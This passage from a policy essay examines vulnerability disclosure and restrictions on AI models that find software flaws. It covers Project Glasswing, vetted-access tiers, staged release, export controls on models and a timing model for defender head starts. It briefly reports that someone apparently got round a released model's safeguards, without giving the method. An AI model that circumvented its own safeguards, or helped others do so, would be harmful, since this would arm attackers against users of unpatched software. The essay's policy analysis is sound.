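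Project Zero avoids the problem by generally sharing its reports only with the maker. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. But if PHP's developers had told nobody beforehand, the distributors would have started work on the day of the announcement, with attackers already studying the fix. Early sharing is worth the risk when many distributors have to deliver the fix, and probably not when the maker can update every copy itself.

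Selective early disclosure puts those left out at a disadvantage, such as a small hosting company competing with large ones that had weeks to prepare. Levy and Granick's old objection that nobody can choose the recipients fairly still applies. Anthropic has faced a version of this complaint about Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic loosened its rules on sharing, and that financial regulators had privately pressed for findings to reach people outside the group of partners.

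OpenAI's process also doesn't protect machines that will never get the patch. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer supports. Greig also cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. PHP's developers helped distributors adapt the fix for some old versions. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators who have lost administrative access to their own systems should use a flaw to get in and patch them. That might be the only way to reach some machines, but it means attacking a system to repair it, and a mistake could break it.

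### When maintainers cannot keep up

A deadline can make a maker prioritize a flaw, but it doesn't add people to fix flaws, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. Two days later, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that the company's system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, including a proposed patch for each.

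Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a month and receives reports of 30. The backlog grows by 20 a month, so after six weeks it stands at 30, and a new report has to wait three months for its turn. From then on, if the project handles reports in order, it will miss a 90-day deadline for every new one. Shortening the deadline to 45 days would only lead researchers to publish more unfixed flaws. The project could handle the worst flaws first, but it has to read a report to know how bad the flaw is.

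Security teams spend much of their time reading reports. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid developers who read every report and try to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict.

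Some maintainers want to stop keeping reports of AI-found flaws secret. Jeremy Stanley, who works on the cloud software OpenStack, wrote in April on an Openwall mailing list (2026) that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily find a flaw that an AI had found, and to stop handling these flaws under embargo. In a follow-up on Openwall, a maintainer explained that managing so many reports privately was causing accidental leaks, and that developers were already pasting secret reports into public AI services to save time. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help.

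A reply on Openwall objected that dropping the embargo would not reduce the workload, because every public flaw forces companies to interrupt other work and they would lose time to constant false alarms. Researchers may also stop reporting. One who had reported about a dozen problems in OpenStack wrote on Openwall that he would not have sent one of them if he had known the project would make it public.

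The PHP case gives Stanley's assumption some support, because three organisations found the same underlying problem within two weeks. But all three were skilled teams examining PHP at about the same time, and two were in the same OpenAI programme. Publishing a report immediately may well get a minor flaw fixed sooner in a project with many contributors, but doing the same with the PHP flaws would have exposed millions of websites for ten weeks.

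AI companies can reduce the load their reports place on maintainers. Anthropic tries to send reports only as fast as maintainers can handle them. The delay puts users at risk, because anyone who finds an unreported flaw can exploit it, and the disclosure deadline doesn't start until the flaw is reported. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in which security engineers check the AI's findings and help write patches before adding to a maintainer's work. This is the better remedy if the patches are good, because it produces more fixes. Someone who knows the software still has to review each patch, and the incomplete PHP fix shows how hard it is to get one right even when several paid developers drop everything else.

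### Law in China and the European Union

Governments have begun to regulate who learns of a vulnerability first. Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, the maker of a network product must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers may not publish details before the maker has a fix, unless they have assessed the need for early publication with the maker and informed the authorities. They also may not publish tools made specifically to exploit flaws, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

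China's rules partly resemble coordinated disclosure. The main danger is that they give the state a steady supply of unpatched flaws that it can use before anyone else knows about them. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry that receives the reports shares them with bodies that include part of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. The timing fits, but those groups were also becoming more capable for other reasons, and outsiders cannot trace a particular attack to a mandatory report.

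The rules may also discourage researchers from promptly reporting flaws to foreign makers, even though such reports are allowed. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The report benefited users around the world, but the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

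Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

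The reporting duty covers only flaws already under attack, so European governments don't automatically learn of every flaw that a researcher reports. The law also sets no general date for publishing technical details. Manufacturers bear the administrative burden, which is heaviest for small companies that have to write a report while still working out what happened.

The risk is similar to the one in China, though smaller. In 2023, while the law was under negotiation, dozens of security experts warned that government databases of unpatched flaws would tempt spies and hackers. The final text lets the national team delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons. Attackers already know about these flaws, so a leak would reveal less than a leak of secret ones, but it could still give other attackers a zero-day that only one group had been using. The duty is less than three months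 old, so it is too early to tell whether the resulting warnings help other users protect themselves sooner.

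## Norms for publishing attack research and releasing AI systems

Disclosure deadlines don't help with attack techniques, agent frameworks or AI models that can find flaws by themselves, so researchers, companies and governments have tried other restrictions, from ethics review to export control. The most promising restriction is to give defenders a new model some months before everyone else. But this leaves out many defenders and stops working once somebody releases a comparable model without restrictions.

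The entries in the table are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Restriction | Can outsiders check the research? | Defenders left out | Enforcement | Time gained before open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Yes | None | Only at that conference | Almost none |
| Withholding exploits and logs | Partly | Those who can't get access on request | Up to each author | Days for a simple tool, longer for a secret flaw |
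| Hosting rules | Yes | Few | Easy on one site, hard elsewhere | Days |
| Staged release | Only after full release | Most, for a while | Easy for the developer | Months |
| Vetted access to a model | Only if approved | Many, especially small ones | Easy while the developer runs the model | Months |
| Export control | Only if permitted | Foreign ones, or everybody | Strong at home, weak abroad | Little if rivals have similar models |

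### Ethics review

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux's developers deliberately flawed fixes to see whether anyone would catch them. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the resulting paper. In 2021 the Linux developers banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Leading security conferences have since paid more attention to ethics, and USENIX Security now requires every submission to discuss it.

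The Minnesota case was about how researchers treated people during a study. Reviewers find it harder to judge whether readers could misuse a study's results, because they rarely know what attackers already have. USENIX Security also expects authors to share their code and data unless they can justify withholding them, so when a paper presents a hacking agent, reviewers have to weigh that expectation against the risk of misuse.

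Review doesn't hinder defenders, and it might lead more authors to weigh harms against benefits explicitly, which Happe and Cito found was rare. But it usually comes too late to keep a method secret, because many authors post their papers and code online before conference reviewers read them, and both can stay online after a rejection.

### Publishing results without the exploits

Heldt and colleagues tested AI agents on software flaws, some of which were still unpatched. They published anonymised scores and the scripts that turn those scores into the paper's tables, but withheld the private source code, the exploit instructions, the patches and the logs of the agents' actions. They also concealed the names of the software and some of the types of weakness, since either could help someone find the flaws.

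They also had a scientific reason for secrecy. If they published the tasks with solutions, future models could learn the answers in training or look them up, and the test would no longer measure whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem. Withholding the tasks and solutions makes the current results harder to check but can make the next evaluation more trustworthy.

Outsiders can redo the arithmetic but not the grading, which matters because the researchers wrote the graders themselves. When they replayed 41 checks for one task, seven of the checks passed a version of the program that did not work at all, although a separate control rejected it. The researchers reported this, but readers can't look for similar problems in the other tasks.

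Heldt and colleagues offer other researchers controlled access and help reproducing the whole study. This is a good compromise if they answer requests promptly and don't turn away critics. They can also disclose some of what they withheld once the flaws are patched.

How much time researchers gain by withholding their work depends on what they withhold. A working exploit for a secret flaw may be worth withholding until a fix is released, but there is little reason to withhold a hacking agent as simple as the one Fang and colleagues tested.

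Publishing evaluation scores is easier to justify than publishing attack methods. A report that a model can take over a simulated company network may attract some attackers to that model, but it doesn't include instructions for repeating the attack. Governments and companies need the scores to decide how urgently to prepare.

### Rules for hosting exploit code

Websites that host code can remove an exploit even if its author wants it public. In March 2021, while attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange mail servers on a large scale, a researcher posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, about a week after Microsoft had released a patch. GitHub took it down, which angered many security researchers, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and the exploit was for a Microsoft product.

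GitHub revised its rules that June after asking for comments. The new policy explicitly allows exploits and other dual-use security research. It forbids using GitHub to directly support an unlawful attack, for instance by hosting files for malware to download. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use material to disrupt an ongoing attack. It prefers to put the material behind a login rather than delete it, and authors can appeal.

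This rule makes sense for exploits because it targets attacks and leaves defenders' tools alone, but it does little to slow the spread of agent frameworks. A framework like CyberStrikeAI, the platform linked to the FortiGate attacker, has legitimate uses in security testing and would normally be allowed. An attacker who has already downloaded it no longer needs GitHub. A stricter rule could make such frameworks harder to find, but their developers could move to another host, and defenders who follow the rules would probably lose access first.

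### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

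In August, two computer science graduates released their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. The full restriction had therefore lasted about six months. GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the staged release worked.

The precedent matters most for open-weight models, since a developer can't take one back after release. A developer could offer a new model as a supervised service for a few months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. This would delay independent research that needs the weights and put the developer behind any competitor that released immediately.

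### Project Glasswing

The main recent case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

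On 2 June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced capabilities. If 200,000 need access, the roughly 200 participants in June were one in a thousand of them. That understates the programme's reach, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux also protects people outside the programme.

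Independent researchers did not get the model. Mosk found that they moved to other software rather than giving up. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no less likely to be active in a given month. The shift may have helped users of that other software, although researchers who had spent years learning one company's products presumably found that knowledge less useful.

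Anthropic's existing terms excluded Russian firms as well as Chinese ones. Many people outside those countries use Huawei or Lenovo products, so the exclusion leaves some foreign users less protected too. The argument for excluding Chinese firms is serious, because under China's reporting rules a firm with Mythos might have supplied state hackers with flaws while fixing its own software.

Anthropic chose the participants, which gave it a lot of power over other companies' security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A small company that makes hospital software has as much reason as a bank to want a head start, but is much less likely to get a meeting with Anthropic.

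### Vetted access

OpenAI had a similar arrangement, Trusted Access for Cyber, which the America First Policy Institute describes as giving trusted defenders a model before wide release. On 30 April OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Both companies now sell general models that refuse some hacking requests, with fewer restrictions for people the companies have checked.

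In August, Anthropic began offering limited access to Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't give the model instructions. This is much safer than direct access, but an attacker who passes off someone else's code as their own could still use the service to find flaws to exploit.

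Direct access widened in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels, all of which include Mythos models:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users.
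- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Independent researchers therefore had to wait six months for Mythos, and they still can't use it to develop exploits unless they work for an approved organisation. This is a loss because a working exploit often persuades a maker to act, as it did with PHP.

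The checks are much stricter than those of the alliance that Levy criticised in 2001. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A well-funded state could probably still set up a front company that passed. But Anthropic normally keeps records of what participants do and can cut off their access, whereas someone who emails an exploit to the wrong person can't withdraw it. This is the main advantage of vetting users of a hosted model over vetting readers of a paper, which the biosecurity board tried to do with bird flu research.

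An earlier version of the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in October, lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including doubts about its identity, a legal environment in which someone could compel it to hand over access, and mainly military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable but broad enough to justify almost any refusal.

### How long a head start should last

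*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the timing of such a release. A developer can give its new AI model to everyone, to defenders first, or to nobody. An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it and then write, test and release a patch. The patch takes about nine more weeks to reach all users, and the attacker can use it to work out an exploit once it is released.

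Each side attempts one step a week. If the chance of success at a step is κ, that step takes 1/κ weeks on average, so

average time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

They estimate that Mythos Preview gives a 31% weekly chance of finding the flaw and a 26% weekly chance of turning it into an exploit. An attacker with the model needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, the chances are 22% and 14%, and the attacker needs an average of 11.7 weeks. The table also shows the defender's time, calculated the same way but with a week added to release a finished patch.

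| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch released |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 |
| Everyone | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 |
| Defenders only | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 |
| Attackers only | Week 7.1 | Week 13.2 |

Giving the AI system to everyone speeds up both sides but increases the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three, because the attacker has fewer steps. The patch comes first only when defenders alone have the system. In the full model, which also accounts for how slowly patches are installed, giving defenders a head start cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing the system to everyone.

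The best head start was calculated to be 24 weeks when the two sides were racing over two flaws, and 12 weeks when there was only one. Neither number is a reliable guide, because both depend on how much a week's delay costs the developer, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that. The success rates are also estimates, from five versions of GPT-5.1 told to act as different security experts. The general conclusion is more reliable, because a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases when they varied these rates at random, depending on which two models they compared.

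The model assumes that the developer decides when attackers get the new capability. A 24-week head start from Glasswing's launch would have lasted until 22 September, but OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was on general release by 30 April. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have preserved some of the head start. Open-weight models will probably end it in 2027, if the earlier estimates of their lag are right.

The model also has only one defender, who gets access immediately. If attackers get a comparable AI model from somewhere else, a company outside Glasswing is closer to the last row of the table, a case that Landolt and colleagues did not study. In that row, the patch comes six weeks after the exploit. A long head start for a few hundred organisations could therefore be worse than a shorter one for many thousands.

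### Wassenaar and intrusion software

Governments have tried to control attack tools through export law, with mixed results. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. The controls covered systems for creating, operating and delivering such software, and the technology for developing it.

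Each member writes its own rules. The US draft of May 2015 was so broad that a researcher might have needed a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague or report a flaw to a foreign vendor. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of legal uncertainty. After hundreds of mostly critical comments, the US government dropped the draft and returned to negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The US rules that took effect in March 2022 include these exemptions.

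The researchers were right to oppose the draft, since it would have hindered the people who get flaws fixed. But US export law generally exempts software that anyone can download freely, so the controls can stop a company from selling a surveillance system to a repressive government but can't stop a programmer from posting a similar tool online. As a response to the proliferation argument, the controls therefore leave out the main way attack methods spread, which is free publication.

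### Export controls on AI models

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to AI models themselves. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released to the public, is a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards.

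Anthropic couldn't immediately separate its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence against this account.

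About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), 19 days after the shutdown began.

Nobody has shown that the restriction on Mythos stopped an attack. It did cut off defenders, including allied governments already using Mythos to look for flaws, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for an order against one company, but it would be less so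 if the government had restricted every comparable American model and foreign ones were still a year behind.

The order was easy to enforce because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, but its legality is less clear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export when the model's files never leave the company. With open-weight models, anyone can copy the files, and no order can retrieve them. American law also doesn't bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether such files are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

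The order also affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, delaying the general release until July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a voluntary framework is no longer voluntary once the government has punished a company in this way. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, similarly calls the June order the mandatory approval that the executive order had disclaimed. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House was also deciding which organisations could have early access, although a White House official denied approving releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

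The administration completed its framework in August but kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it limits access to a model during the 30-day review and requires detailed logs of who uses it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. Defenders can't plan for the rules or challenge a refusal without being able to read them.

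Many of the critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic itself wants the government to have that power under a transparent law based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power, under which the government would have to give its reasons publicly and its decisions could be challenged in court. These safeguards would slow the government down a little, but that seems acceptable given how little time the June order gained.

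### Legal protection for researchers

An independent researcher who tests someone else's system can face prosecution or a lawsuit, even if the aim is to get a flaw fixed. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access and has no general exception for research. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. A common proposal is therefore to write the protection into law and extend it to private lawsuits.

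Belgium has had such a law since 2023. It protects people who look for security flaws without permission, as long as they mean no harm, do no more than necessary and report what they find promptly. They also need the national cybersecurity centre's consent before publishing. That condition makes the law easier for companies to accept, but researchers can't put pressure on a company that ignores their report by threatening to publish without consent. A better rule would protect anyone who reports a flaw first and then waits for a fixed period, such as 90 days, before publishing.

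AI companies can also close the accounts of researchers who study their models without going to court. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. The group behind the letter also suggested that independent reviewers, rather than the companies, decide who qualifies for these protections.

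Restricted models make that suggestion more important. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a participant's access at its sole discretion, and its published remedy for rejected applicants is to reapply after seven days. An outside body that heard appeals could help legitimate researchers who have unusual credentials or whose findings have embarrassed the company. It would have to protect the company's security information and decide quickly, because an appeal is of little use if rivals release a similar model before it is decided.
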